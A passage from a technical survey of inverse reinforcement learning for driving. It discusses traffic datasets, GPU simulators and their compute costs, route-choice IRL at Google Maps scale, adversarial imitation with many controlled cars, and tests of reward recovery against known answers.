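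Demonstrations under different dynamics can shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. A reward distorted by shaping fits the behaviour under one set of dynamics but will usually predict the wrong behaviour under another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites recent proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can remove the ambiguity. The paper's own algorithm chooses which dynamics to use next. It first cycles through all the available options to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly requests demonstrations under the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the estimated reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to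 five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and is the same in every environment, and that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. The extension to imperfect demonstrators adds an error proportional to how far they fall short of optimal. Villin and colleagues mention driving simulators as a natural use, since changing the road conditions costs little compared with hiring a person to drive.

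Existing traffic logs contain a variety of maps and traffic densities, which may narrow the feasible set without new experiments. But the drivers were not assigned to these conditions, so people who drive in a dense city centre may differ from those who drive on a rural road. A method that assumes all drivers share one reward will treat any such difference as evidence about that reward.

Observing drivers in more environments also doesn't separate their preferences from their beliefs unless researchers know what the drivers believe. If a new merge halves the danger and both drivers halve their estimates of it, the driver with a collision penalty of 20 and the driver with a penalty of 100 both go from yielding 88% of the time to 73%, and remain indistinguishable. Researchers could ask drivers how likely they think the other car is to brake, or let them practise until they have learned the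 true risk.

An intervention can test the explanations more directly. In a driving simulator with human participants, the experimenter can make the car behind brake every time, until the participant trusts it to. A participant who still yields after that is probably not worried about a collision. The experimenter can also stage rare manoeuvres that logs lack, such as the car on the hard shoulder, and record how people respond.

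## Data and compute: what large-scale inference costs

Experiments with human participants are slow and small, so large-scale IRL mostly uses recorded traffic. The usual source is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the robotaxi company Waymo collected with the sensors on its cars in six US cities. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes 574 hours of recordings in 20-second segments, with ten samples a second. The segments contain 7.64 million *tracks*, each the path of one vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, along with maps and the states of traffic lights. More than 32 road users appear in 46% of the scenes, and more than 64 appear in 11%.

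Researchers usually work with shorter windows cut from these segments. According to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), each window lasts 9.1 seconds. The first 1.1 seconds are history, and a model has to simulate the other 8 for up to 128 road users. The training set has 486,995 windows, many of which overlap. The training, validation and test sets together have 576,012 windows from 103,354 segments. These windows total about 1,460 hours, two and a half times the length of the actual recordings, so counting windows overstates the amount of independent evidence.

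Straight driving and car-following dominate ordinary driving logs, while forced merges on congested ramps are rare (*An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving*, 2026). To find more interactions, Waymo's researchers searched a much larger archive for merges, lane changes, turns across traffic, close passes and high accelerations. This gives IRL more interactions to learn from, but it also skews the averages that maximum-entropy IRL matches. For example, selecting recordings partly for high acceleration makes drivers appear to mind harsh braking less than they do.

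Drones record all the traffic from above but cover fewer places. *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019) presents recordings of merges, roundabouts and junctions from several driving cultures. Ettinger and colleagues count 16.5 hours of recordings and about 40,000 tracks in the dataset, from six cities in four countries. The average track lasts about 20 seconds, compared with 7 seconds in Waymo's segments, where road users leave sensor range or disappear behind other vehicles. *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data* (2025) introduces a drone dataset from the company DeepScenario, with over 175,000 tracks of 14 types of road user. Nobody is hidden from view, but the recordings come from only five locations. *DeepUrban* (2026) uses 20-second scenes from the company's drone recordings. Because the drone records all the vehicles equally well, a planner can take the place of any of them.

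### What the recordings leave out

A track is one demonstration by one driver in one situation. Waymo's files give each road user an ID within a scene but don't identify the drivers, so a driver who appears in two scenes counts as two people. One demonstration is too little data to fit a separate reward for each driver, so researchers pool the tracks and fit the reward of an average driver, who may not resemble any real driver.

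A nine-second window is also too short to show some of the reasons for a driver's behaviour. A car at 15 metres per second covers about 135 metres in that time, so a driver who moves right for an exit a kilometre ahead will look like someone who prefers the right-hand lane. Nor would it show that a driver loses patience after two minutes in a queue.

The recordings also lack the drivers' actions. According to Waymo's *Motion* page, each sample contains position, velocity, heading, size and a flag for whether the measurement is valid, but no pedal or steering positions. The standard forms of GAIL and AIRL compare state-action pairs, so using them requires inferring the actions that would have produced the recorded motion.

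Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, do this by running their simulator's vehicle model backwards. In that model, an action moves the car forward by Δx and sideways by Δy, and turns it by Δψ. For a car at (x, y) with heading ψ, whose next recorded position and heading are (x′, y′) and ψ′, the action is

Δx = cos ψ · (x′ − x) + sin ψ · (y′ − y)

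Δy = −sin ψ · (x′ − x) + cos ψ · (y′ − y)

Δψ = ψ′ − ψ.

Replaying these actions reproduces the recorded paths with an average error of one millimetre. However, their policy can only choose from a fixed list of values. Rounding the actions to such a list increases the error to about 10 centimetres and causes collisions in 0.4% of the replays, compared with none for the unrounded actions.

Other vehicle models are harder to invert. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator whose default model has no exact inverse. The simulator also offers a simpler model that can be inverted exactly, but it ignores vehicle length, so long and short vehicles turn the same way. The researcher's choice of model therefore affects the reconstructed actions and any reward that scores them.

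Small position errors become large errors in acceleration. To estimate acceleration from positions 0.1 seconds apart, one computes (x₊ − 2x + x₋)/0.1², where x₋ and x₊ are the positions before and after x. If each position has an independent error of one centimetre, the acceleration has an error of √6 × 0.01/0.01 ≈ 2.4 metres per second squared, which is as much as fairly firm braking. Smoothing the tracks reduces this error but also removes some of the real jerks that a comfort term in the reward should measure.

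Waymo limits the noise by processing the recordings afterwards with large models that can use later measurements to correct earlier ones, which a system running live in the car can't do. Some noise remains, especially in the tracks of other road users, so Cornelisse and colleagues took demonstrations only from the car that made the recording. However, that car's driver is the hardest to identify. Cornelisse and colleagues say an expert drove it manually, whereas Waymo describes the dataset as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving. A reward inferred from that car's tracks may therefore partly describe Waymo's own software.

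Instead of reconstructing actions, a method can learn from observations alone by giving the discriminator pairs of consecutive states. GAIL is easy to adapt to this. AIRL is harder because its discriminator uses the probability that the current policy gives to the demonstrated action, and the log doesn't include that action. Using next states also brings the other drivers' actions into the discriminator's input.

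Most of these simulators also give the learner each driver's destination. Kazemkhani and colleagues and Cornelisse and colleagues both use a road user's last recorded position as its goal and include the goal's location in the policy's observation. Another simulator, *PufferDrive*, comes from Emerge Lab, a New York University research group that also helped build GPUDrive. Its documentation distinguishes working out where a person is heading from getting there in a human-like way, and addresses only the second. The last recorded position is just where the recording stopped. If a driver slowed down to let another car merge, the goal is further back than it would otherwise have been, so it already reveals part of the decision that IRL is supposed to explain.

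GPUDrive also uses goals to decide which road users a policy controls. By default, these are only the ones that start more than two metres from their goal, about 11 per scene on average. The rule is meant to exclude parked cars, but it also excludes a driver who waits at a junction for the whole nine seconds and who may be the scene's best example of yielding. About 2% of goals are unreachable because of map errors, such as a car park exit labelled as a solid road edge. GPUDrive moves those road users by log replay.

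Recorded driving data contains almost no crashes. In Cornelisse and colleagues' sample of about 10,000 trajectories, the collision rate was 0.0%. This is a problem when the reward includes a collision penalty, because the model always predicts slightly more collisions than the zero in the log, so every update makes the penalty larger. Its final size depends on the regularization or on when the researcher stops training, which makes it a very poor measure of how much drivers fear a crash.

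### How the simulators reach their speed

GPUDrive runs hundreds of independent traffic scenes, called *worlds*, in parallel on one graphics processor (GPU). Checking every pair of road users for a collision would take time proportional to the square of their number, so the program first uses a tree of boxes to discard pairs that are far apart. It also removes unneeded points from straight road lines, which leaves 10 to 15 times fewer points, and reserves memory only for road users that are present.

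Simulator speeds are easy to misread because researchers count steps differently. Advancing a scene with 50 road users by a tenth of a second could count as one step or as 50. Kazemkhani and colleagues report a peak of 2.3 million steps a second, counting every road user in every scene, including parked cars. Counting only road users that a policy could control, they report about 200,000. With 11 such road users per scene, that is roughly 18,000 steps a second if advancing a whole scene counts as one step.

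PufferDrive is a rebuild of GPUDrive, with a simulator compiled from C that advances many scenes in one batch. It precomputes which road segments are near each point on a grid, so it doesn't have to search for them at every step. In *PufferDrive 2.0*, Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compare it with GPUDrive and with Nocturne, an older simulator that runs on CPUs. They measured full training speed on one RTX 4080, a consumer GPU, and counted only the steps of agents that were learning.

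| Simulator | Agent steps per second in training | Time until agents reach 80% of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | about 48 hours |
| GPUDrive | 50,000 | about 1.7 hours |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | about 4 minutes |

The GPUDrive paper reports that its own system trains much faster, at 200,000 to 500,000 controlled agent steps per second. The speed depends on the hardware and on how much road each agent sees, so comparisons between papers are only rough.

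Some of PufferDrive's speed comes from simplification. By default it allows 32 road users per scene, though nearly half of Waymo's scenes contain more, and each agent sees others only within 50 metres. On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers that distance in under two seconds. A human driver about to merge can see much further back and may wait for a fast car 80 metres away. The simulated observation leaves that car out, so IRL has to attribute the delay to the reward.

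### What an inner loop costs

Classical IRL must retrain its policy each time the reward changes. If training a policy takes N steps, the simulator runs v steps per second, and the reward changes K times, the total time is KN/v seconds.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues provide a realistic value for N. They trained a driving policy for 20 billion steps in 15 hours on one GPU, or about 370,000 steps a second. They used a simple hand-written reward and a penalty for departing from cloned human driving, rather than inferring an objective. Retraining the policy from scratch for each of 100 reward updates would take 1,500 GPU-hours. A single run would take 116 days at Nocturne's speed. Vinitsky and Cornelisse (2024), in *Building Digital Twins via GPU-Accelerated Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write that simulator speed was the bottleneck in their earlier work, which is why they developed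 GPUDrive.

Fewer steps may be enough. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated drivers reached 99.8% of their goals after 1 billion steps, with a collision rate of 0.4%.

| Steps per policy | Steps per second | One policy | 100 reward updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2,000 | 116 days | 32 years |
| 20 billion | 370,000 | 15 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 1 billion | 370,000 | 45 minutes | 75 hours |

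A university laboratory could do the computation in the last row, at least for a reward with a few weights. Training a neural network reward, however, typically takes thousands of updates. At 45 minutes each, 10,000 updates would take 7,500 hours, or about ten months on one GPU. Starting each policy from the previous one would greatly reduce this time, since a small change in the reward should need only a small change in driving.

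Comparisons between reward updates are also noisy when there are many drivers. Two training runs on the same reward can produce different conventions about who goes first at a merge, so a change in average behaviour after an update may be unrelated to the reward. Averaging over several runs per update reduces this noise but again multiplies the compute required.

GAIL and AIRL avoid nested IRL's repeated training runs, so they need about as much compute as a single run, plus what the discriminator uses. At 20 billion steps, they would take roughly 15 hours or a few times that, compared with 1,500 hours for nested IRL.

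The drawback of this saving is that no policy ever learns from the final reward alone. The policy at the end of adversarial training has learned from a long series of changing rewards, and the last one only had to correct the mistakes that policy was still making. Early on, the cars may drive backwards or leave the road, and the discriminator learns to penalise this. Once they stop, the discriminator no longer receives examples of such driving, and later updates can change its scores for reversing without anyone noticing. A new policy that starts with random actions will reverse often in its first hours of training, and the final reward might not discourage it.

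A *re-training test* checks the recovered reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. Fu and colleagues ran a version of this test with their four-legged robot. For driving, it would take one more training run, which is little compute compared with nested IRL. Nested IRL that trains every policy from scratch already performs the same test at each update.

### Why the networks cost more than the physics

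Moving one simulated car forward one step takes a few dozen arithmetic operations, plus collision checks against its neighbours, but choosing its action takes far more. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues use a small policy network with 650,000 parameters. Each parameter is used in at least one multiplication and one addition, so choosing one action takes at least 1.3 million operations. Learning from that step adds roughly three times as many.

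Moving the data also takes time. Each observation in their set-up contains 1,124 numbers, and the policy learns from batches of 524,288 steps, so one batch of observations takes up about 2.4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap between GPUDrive's raw speed and its training speed to memory layout and batching overheads.

GPUDrive can simulate 200,000 controllable agent steps a second but trains at 50,000. At those rates, each agent step takes 20 microseconds during training, of which simulation accounts for 5. Even an infinitely fast simulator would only raise the training speed to about 67,000 steps a second. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different tests, but it suggests that faster simulation alone would not have helped much.

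Adversarial IRL adds computation to the part of training that is already slow. The discriminator has to score every simulated step and learn from both simulated and recorded driving. In AIRL it contains two learned functions, g and h, and h has to evaluate both the current state and the next one. If each is as large as the policy network, scoring a step takes about three times as much computation as choosing the action. Larger networks need much more. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues report that another group, which used a large traffic model called SMART as its reference for human driving, trained for only 1 billion steps, largely because SMART took so much computation to run.

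### Route choice at the scale of Google Maps

IRL has worked at a far larger scale on a different driving problem, route choice. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred what people want from a route, as Ziebart and colleagues had done for taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained a reward with 360 million parameters on 110 million recorded trips, using a road graph with 200 million states. The trips come from people using navigation, so the traveller chose the destination, unlike the endpoint of a nine-second traffic log.

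Maximum-entropy IRL must account for every possible route to the destination. Its calculation spreads outwards from the destination one road segment at a time, which takes many steps on a large graph. Barnes and colleagues' method, *Receding Horizon Inverse Planning*, does the full calculation only for the next H turns and assumes that the traveller takes the best route after that.

1. Under the current reward r, find the best route to the destination from every segment s with a standard shortest-path algorithm, and call its total reward v(s).
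2. Repeat H times: for each turn a from s onto segment s′, compute Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s′), then replace v(s) with log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the turns.
3. Simulate a traveller who takes each of the next H turns with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a) and then follows the best route.
4. Raise the reward of segments that real travellers used more often than the simulated ones, and lower it where they used them less.

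If two turns have Q values of −10 and −11, the simulated traveller takes the better one 73% of the time. With H = 0, the traveller always takes the best route, and with unlimited H the method becomes maximum-entropy IRL. In tests on a group of cities, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may choose routes this way, weighing all the nearby options and only approximating the more distant ones.

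Barnes and colleagues also compressed the graph. The computer stores the same number of exits for every junction, so a few junctions with many exits waste space at all the others. They split those junctions into smaller ones, which avoids the waste without changing any route. They also merged two segments when the first led only to the second, since there is no choice to make there. Together, these changes made training 2.7 times faster in the test region, with almost no effect on accuracy. Finally, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. Training still took 1.4 GPU-years, or about 12,000 GPU-hours, on an older type of chip.

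The reported relative gains are 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds, over a system that uses travel time and hand-tuned penalties. Worldwide, the share of driving routes that exactly matched the traveller's route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The two-wheeler figure comes from a smaller set of test cities because Google has no worldwide data for them. Most of the gain came from using IRL with a very flexible reward. The new algorithm was only 0.4% better than the next-best IRL method for driving and 0.2% better for two-wheelers.

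Much of that flexibility comes from giving every road segment its own adjustable reward, so the learned rewards can misrepresent travellers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody closes. Travellers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. That reward compensates for the map error and doesn't show that travellers preferred the segment. Preferences also varied by place, and using one region's reward in another reduced accuracy by up to 9.1%.

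The road graph makes this scale possible because it stays the same while the traveller plans. A turn always leads to the same segment, and other people appear only as a predicted travel time, so the program can score each segment once and reuse the result for any trip. Regions can train separately because a trip in Cairo has no effect on one in Kyoto. (Route choices do interact through congestion, but Barnes and colleagues use fixed travel-time predictions and leave this out.)

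A merge has no fixed graph like a road network's, because the other drivers react. The planner therefore has to consider the states of all the cars jointly. Even if position and speed together allowed only 1,000 states per car, three cars would have a billion joint states, five times as many as in Google's worldwide road graph, and four would have a trillion. These are too many to enumerate, so methods for interacting drivers have to sample them in a simulator.

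## Controlled experiments: from one controlled car to sixty-four

With a fast simulator, researchers can add controlled cars in steps and find the point at which IRL stops working. He, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on GPUDrive*, which they presented as an abstract and a poster at the first New York Reinforcement Learning Workshop in September 2025. The abstract uses demonstrations from human drivers, while the poster uses demonstrations from a trained policy, so their results aren't directly comparable.

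### Learning from human drivers

He and colleagues trained policies with GAIL in 75 GPUDrive worlds, using PPO to improve the policy. The discriminator received either a car's observation alone or the observation together with the action. They measured how many cars reached their goals, collided or left the road. Training used none of these measures, so a GAIL policy could learn to avoid crashes only by imitating drivers who avoid them. The measures are therefore more informative here than for a policy rewarded for reaching its goal and penalized for crashing.

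According to the abstract, there is one human demonstration per controlled car per world. With one controlled car in each world, this gives 75 recordings of about nine seconds each, or 11 minutes of driving. The human drivers, included as a reference, reach 98.67% of goals and collide in 1.33% of cases, which matches 74 of the 75 cars reaching their goals and one colliding. The one collision is probably an error in the tracks or in their replay, since recorded traffic contains almost no crashes.

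Plain GAIL worked with one controlled car, but its results got worse as He and colleagues raised the limit to 2, 16 and 64 controlled cars per world. Many worlds have fewer cars to control than the limit allows. GPUDrive's scenes contain about 11 controllable cars on average, so if the 75 worlds are typical, raising the limit from 16 to 64 affects only the busiest ones.

The size of the decline is uncertain because each setting had only one training run, with one random seed, and the sample is small. If a policy crashed in three of 75 worlds, the 95% confidence interval for its true crash rate would run from about 1% to 11%. A decline over several settings is better evidence than a comparison between any two of them.

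Success with one controlled car also doesn't show that a policy can react to other cars. The replayed cars leave a free space where the original driver went, so a policy that copies the driver's path and timing closely enough never has to react. A second controlled car may be late or in the wrong lane, so the free space is no longer guaranteed. Going from one controlled car to two turns an ordinary Markov decision process into a Markov game, while adding more cars after that only makes the game larger.

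### Learning from a trained policy

For the poster, He and colleagues used demonstrations from a policy trained with PPO. The simulator provides this policy's exact actions, so they don't have to be reconstructed from noisy positions. But the policy crashes in about 10% of its runs among log-replay traffic, so a perfect copy would also crash in about 10%. A learner that crashed in 5% of runs would drive more safely but imitate the policy less accurately. The poster's collision rates should therefore be compared with 10%, not with the human rate of 1.33%.

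The choices that mattered were an AIRL-style reward, the capacity of the discriminator and its regularisation. One possible reason for the effect of the reward is what happens when the discriminator easily recognises simulated driving. Suppose it gives one bad manoeuvre a probability of 0.01 of being a demonstration and an even worse one 0.001. GAIL's rewards for the two are 0.010 and 0.001, which are almost the same, so the policy gets little help in choosing between them. The AIRL rewards are −4.6 and −6.9. (The formula alone doesn't turn GAIL into AIRL, which also needs its special form of discriminator.)

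*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), which He and colleagues cite, compared these rewards on simulated robots. The AIRL reward worked best with demonstrations from trained policies, but GAIL's reward was better with human demonstrations. The benefit reported in the poster might therefore disappear with the human drivers that the abstract describes.

The same comparison found that the reward formula can affect behaviour by favouring longer or shorter runs. Suppose a simulator removes cars once they reach their goal. A car that drives just like the demonstrators has D = 0.5 at each step, and if it arrives after 60 steps it collects 60 × 0.69 ≈ 42 under GAIL's reward, ignoring discounting. A car that dawdles for all 90 steps at D = 0.4 collects more, 90 × 0.51 ≈ 46. The AIRL reward ranks these two cars correctly, giving them 0 and about −36. But it can favour an early crash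 when a car drives very badly. At D = 0.1, each step earns −2.2, so crashing after 10 steps gives a total of −22, while continuing for 90 steps gives −198. One remedy is to let a finished run continue in an *absorbing state*, an artificial end state that the discriminator also scores, so that ending early has no automatic advantage.

Capacity and regularisation matter because the discriminator can be too weak or too strong. A small network may not distinguish a smooth merge from a clumsy one, while a large one can memorise a few dozen demonstrations and reject everything else, including good driving that is new. Fu and colleagues saw a related problem when they tested an older method whose discriminator judged whole trajectories. The discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal. Regularisation usually limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between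 similar inputs, so a policy receives some reward for driving that is nearly right.

The scenes that still failed had opposing traffic in adjacent lanes. The cars pass each other with perhaps a metre or two to spare, and two cars each travelling at 13 metres per second approach each other at 26. If both drift slightly towards the centre line, they can crash, even though neither car's drift would cause a crash alone.

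### Why more controlled cars make learning harder

He and colleagues attribute the decline to each car observing the cars around it. When those cars are also learning, their mistakes become part of its input. This makes it hard to work out whose action deserves the reward or the blame (the credit assignment problem).

Suppose each learning car does something obviously unrealistic in 5% of time steps, independently of the others, and every car can see all the rest. With two controlled cars, 5% of a car's observations include unrealistic behaviour by the other car. With 16 cars, the share that include such behaviour by at least one other car is 54%, and with 64 it is 96%. The discriminator can then recognise nearly all simulated observations as simulated without considering what the car itself did, so the reward hardly depends on the car's own action. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecompGAIL*,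 identify this kind of penalty for other cars' behaviour as a key source of GAIL's instability in traffic.

A shared policy network can make misplaced blame worse. If a car cuts in and scores well for a brisk merge, while the car it forces to brake hard scores badly, the next update makes every car that uses the network more likely to cut in and less likely to brake when another car does.

Controlling more cars also produces more training data from each simulated step, which should average out some of this noise. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the cars share, and early in training they all drive badly in similar ways.

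The decline has other possible explanations. The additional cars bring demonstrations from additional drivers, whose tracks may be noisier and whose behaviour the same network also has to learn. A fixed amount of training also has to cover more situations. Training a policy with up to 64 controlled cars and then letting it control one car among replayed ones could separate these explanations. If it drove well, the trouble would lie mainly in the interaction between simulated cars, whereas bad driving would mean that the policy had failed to learn from the demonstrations.

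A *curriculum*, which starts training with easier cases, might also help. Rahmani and colleagues note that PS-GAIL used one together with its shared policy network. In GPUDrive, training could start with one controlled car and add others once the policy drives competently.

He and colleagues describe their results as early and list re-training and transfer tests as future work. So far they have measured only how well the policies drive, not whether the learned reward can be reused. In April 2026, He's web page still listed the project as in progress, and no fuller version appears to be public.

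### Checking an inference against a known answer

Even a successful re-training test with human demonstrations wouldn't show that the inferred reward is the right one, because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards. Simulated drivers allow a stricter test. The researcher chooses a reward, generates behaviour from it, infers a reward from that behaviour alone and compares the two.

*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) applies this design in two stages to an encounter where two players each choose to go or wait. In the first stage, the researchers fix the players' weights and draw their choices from a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring it. For a method that assumes this equilibrium, any error must come from the inference or from too little data. In the second stage, the choices come from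 an uncontrolled intersection in the traffic simulator SUMO, where cars move continuously and drivers behave partly at random. Errors can now also arise because the simple game describes the traffic poorly.

### Drivers who notice only some of the traffic

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, gave their simulated drivers a hidden attention bias and kept the reward known. A driver in their model notices a subset C of the objects in a scene s, called a *construal*, and then drives as well as possible as if nothing else were there. The probability of choosing a construal is

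π_λ(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + λ · φ(s, C)).

V(s, π_C) is the reward the driver actually collects when noticing only C, and |C| is the number of objects noticed, which represents mental effort. The features φ describe the objects, such as how many are ice patches, and the weights λ determine how strongly the driver is inclined to notice or overlook each type. The driver picks a construal at the start and keeps it to the end.

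An observer sees the driving but not the construal, so the probability of a recorded trajectory adds up all the possibilities:

P(trajectory | λ) = Σ over C of [π_λ(C | s₁) × Π over t of π_C(a_t | s_t)].

The inference looks for the λ that makes the observed driving most probable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver can notice either a slow car ahead or a parked car to one side. Noticing the slow car leads to a reward of 0.9, and noticing the parked car to a reward of 0.2. The only feature is each car's angle from the driver's heading, which is 0.1 radians for the slow car and 1.5 for the parked one. The driver then steers around the slow car. The probability of doing so is 0.6 for a driver who noticed the slow car and 0.05 for one who didn't.

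| Weight λ on the angle | Probability of noticing the slow car | Probability of the observed driving |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (favours what is straight ahead) | 89% | 0.54 |
| 0 | 67% | 0.42 |
| +1 (favours what is to the side) | 33% | 0.23 |

The observed driving is evidence that the weight is negative, but one trajectory is not enough to determine how negative. A good estimate needs many scenes, including some in which the driver misses something.

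Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method in DrivingWorld, a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. A driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the run. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different attention weights, each contributing 125 trajectories from 25 scenarios.

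The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but the weights for parked cars were harder to estimate. Overlooking a parked car reduces the reward so much that the reward term usually determines which construal the driver chooses. If noticing one raises the reward by 80 points, a driver with a weight of −30 and a driver with a weight of +30 will both notice it almost every time and drive the same way. The biases that would be most dangerous were therefore the hardest to infer in this test.

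### What ordinary IRL would conclude

Ordinary IRL assumes that the driver knows about everything in the scene. Suppose an inattentive driver crosses an ice patch without noticing it, with a 20% chance of sliding into a parked car. In a crash they would lose 100 points plus the 100 for reaching the goal, so the expected loss is 40. Going around the patch would lose them only a few points. An analyst who assumes full attention has to infer that driving on ice is worth nearly 40 points to the driver, or that the driver acts erratically. The analyst is confusing preferences with beliefs, as in the merge example, except that here the driver missed a hazard rather than misjudging a risk.

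Banerjee and colleagues checked this with 100 trajectories from a driver inclined to overlook ice. In the IRL fit, they fixed the rewards for goals, cones and parked cars at their true values and fitted bonuses for driving on ice, the amount of randomness and the discount factor. The original driver visited two ice patches between cones about equally often. The fitted policy visited the first and mostly avoided the second, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The fit stayed poor even with the most flexible reward they tried.

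A reward with a separate value for every square and move could probably have matched the driving in that scenario more closely. But its values would be tied to particular squares, so it would predict nothing useful if the ice were somewhere else. An attention weight would still apply there, because it concerns ice in general.

### Attention in Waymo scenes

To try the method on realistic traffic, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten Waymo scenes by hand, most of them involving yielding, merging or lane changes, and ran them in GPUDrive. A policy trained beforehand by reinforcement learning controlled one car, and the other vehicles followed their logged trajectories. To imitate a driver who notices only one vehicle, the researchers deleted the rest from the policy's observation. In one motorway scene, the policy drove almost as well with only the car ahead in its observation as it did with the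 full observation. When the observation included only a car behind, the controlled car headed straight for the goal and crashed.

Each construal contained one vehicle, which gave 166 construals over the ten scenes. Three features described that vehicle: how far it lay from the direction the controlled car was facing, how much the two headings differed, and whether the two cars were approaching each other. The formula for the third feature is positive when the cars move apart, but the text describes positive values as approaching, so the sign of that feature's weight should be interpreted with care. The researchers estimated the value of each construal from 40 simulated runs, which took an hour on one GPU.

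They then created 215 synthetic drivers with different weights. Each contributed 80 trajectories, or about 12 minutes of driving, and inference took about three and a half minutes per driver on a laptop. The estimated weights tracked the true ones across the group. Tests with between 1.5 and 75 minutes of data suggested that 12 minutes was about the minimum for a stable estimate.

Restricting construals to one vehicle at a time keeps the sum over them short. A scene with 15 vehicles has 15 such construals but 32,768 possible subsets, and evaluating every subset at the same speed would take about 200 hours. Real drivers presumably notice several cars at once and shift their attention as they drive.

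The test was also favourable because the same policy network generated the trajectories and calculated their probabilities during inference, so the model of how a driver acts on what they notice was exactly right. No exact model exists for human drivers, and Banerjee and colleagues call validation on human behaviour an important next step. They also assumed the reward was known, whereas someone working from a traffic log would have to infer reward and attention together. If a driver braked unexpectedly late, it could mean that they didn't see the other car or that they didn't mind getting close to it.

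### Several agents with known rewards

In attention-aware inverse planning, one driver reacts to recorded traffic. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) instead presents a test in which several agents respond to one another and each has a known reward. As in the route-choice model, an agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q is the total reward it expects after that action. A network can therefore fit Q to the demonstrated choices directly, and the reward follows from

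r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) over all actions a.

This avoids adversarial training with a discriminator. When there are other agents, Q also depends on their actions, and the method averages Q over their likely actions.

The researchers used two small games, Gems and Overcooked, with two agents each, and an intersection in the driving simulator Highway-Env with four agents. All the demonstrators were simulated. At the intersection, the learned policies scored an average of 1.71 over 1,000 episodes, compared with 1.72 for the demonstrators. The mean squared error between the recovered and true rewards was 3 to 300 times lower than for the competing methods. But the paper gives these errors only as plots, and they could still be large if the competing methods' estimates were bad.

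The intersection policies also learned from much more data than was used in the GPUDrive experiment. They had 70,000 episodes of the same simplified junction, whereas He and colleagues had one demonstration per car in each world. Averaging exactly over the other agents' actions requires |A|^(n−1) combinations for n agents with |A| actions each. With five actions, that is 125 combinations for four cars but about 30 billion for 16. A larger scene would therefore need approximations, and the four-car test provides little evidence of how accurate they would be.

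Known-answer tests can also show which data would separate two motives. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents that weigh their own welfare against that of others. They find that altruism and intrinsic rewards can be told apart reliably if the same agents appear in varied groups. A driver who yields to everyone may be courteous or may be in no hurry, and observing that driver in different groups helps distinguish the two. Groups are easy to rearrange in a simulator, but a traffic log usually shows each driver once, among whichever drivers happened to be nearby.

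Drivers also act on guesses about what the others want. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) introduces a method for inferring those guesses and includes a lane-change scenario with known true values. Each driver's guess about every other driver adds a set of unknowns, so the number of guesses to infer grows from two with two drivers to 4,032 with 64.

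### From a few agents to dense traffic

A known-answer test is most conclusive when the method fails. If a method can't recover a reward from abundant data that fit its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it on human traffic. Success shows only that the method works for drivers who behave as it assumes, because the simulated drivers were built to behave that way.

The four-car intersection and the single controlled car in GPUDrive also avoid the difficulty He and colleagues ran into. With few agents and tens of thousands of episodes, most combinations of behaviour occur many times. In a dense scene, nearly every combination is new, so the learner has to infer from one example whether a car slowed down for the car ahead, for a pedestrian or for a lorry two lanes away.

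Rewards are even more ambiguous when there are several agents. According to *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the rewards that fit a single Nash equilibrium can differ enough to change the nature of the game, for instance from cooperative to competitive. The paper addresses this by adding an entropy term to each agent's objective, which makes the equilibrium unique. As with Yu and colleagues' equilibrium, this helps in a test where the simulated agents behave as assumed, but human drivers may not.

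A more relevant test for traffic would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could train drivers in GPUDrive on a reward they had written themselves, then try to recover that reward from one nine-second recording of each driver, as in a real log. They could then train new drivers on the recovered reward and place them among drivers with a different merging convention. Repeating this with 1, 2, 16 and 64 controlled cars would show whether denser traffic makes the recovered reward worse, or only the policy trained on it.

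## Experiments on traffic logs: assigning the learned reward to the right car

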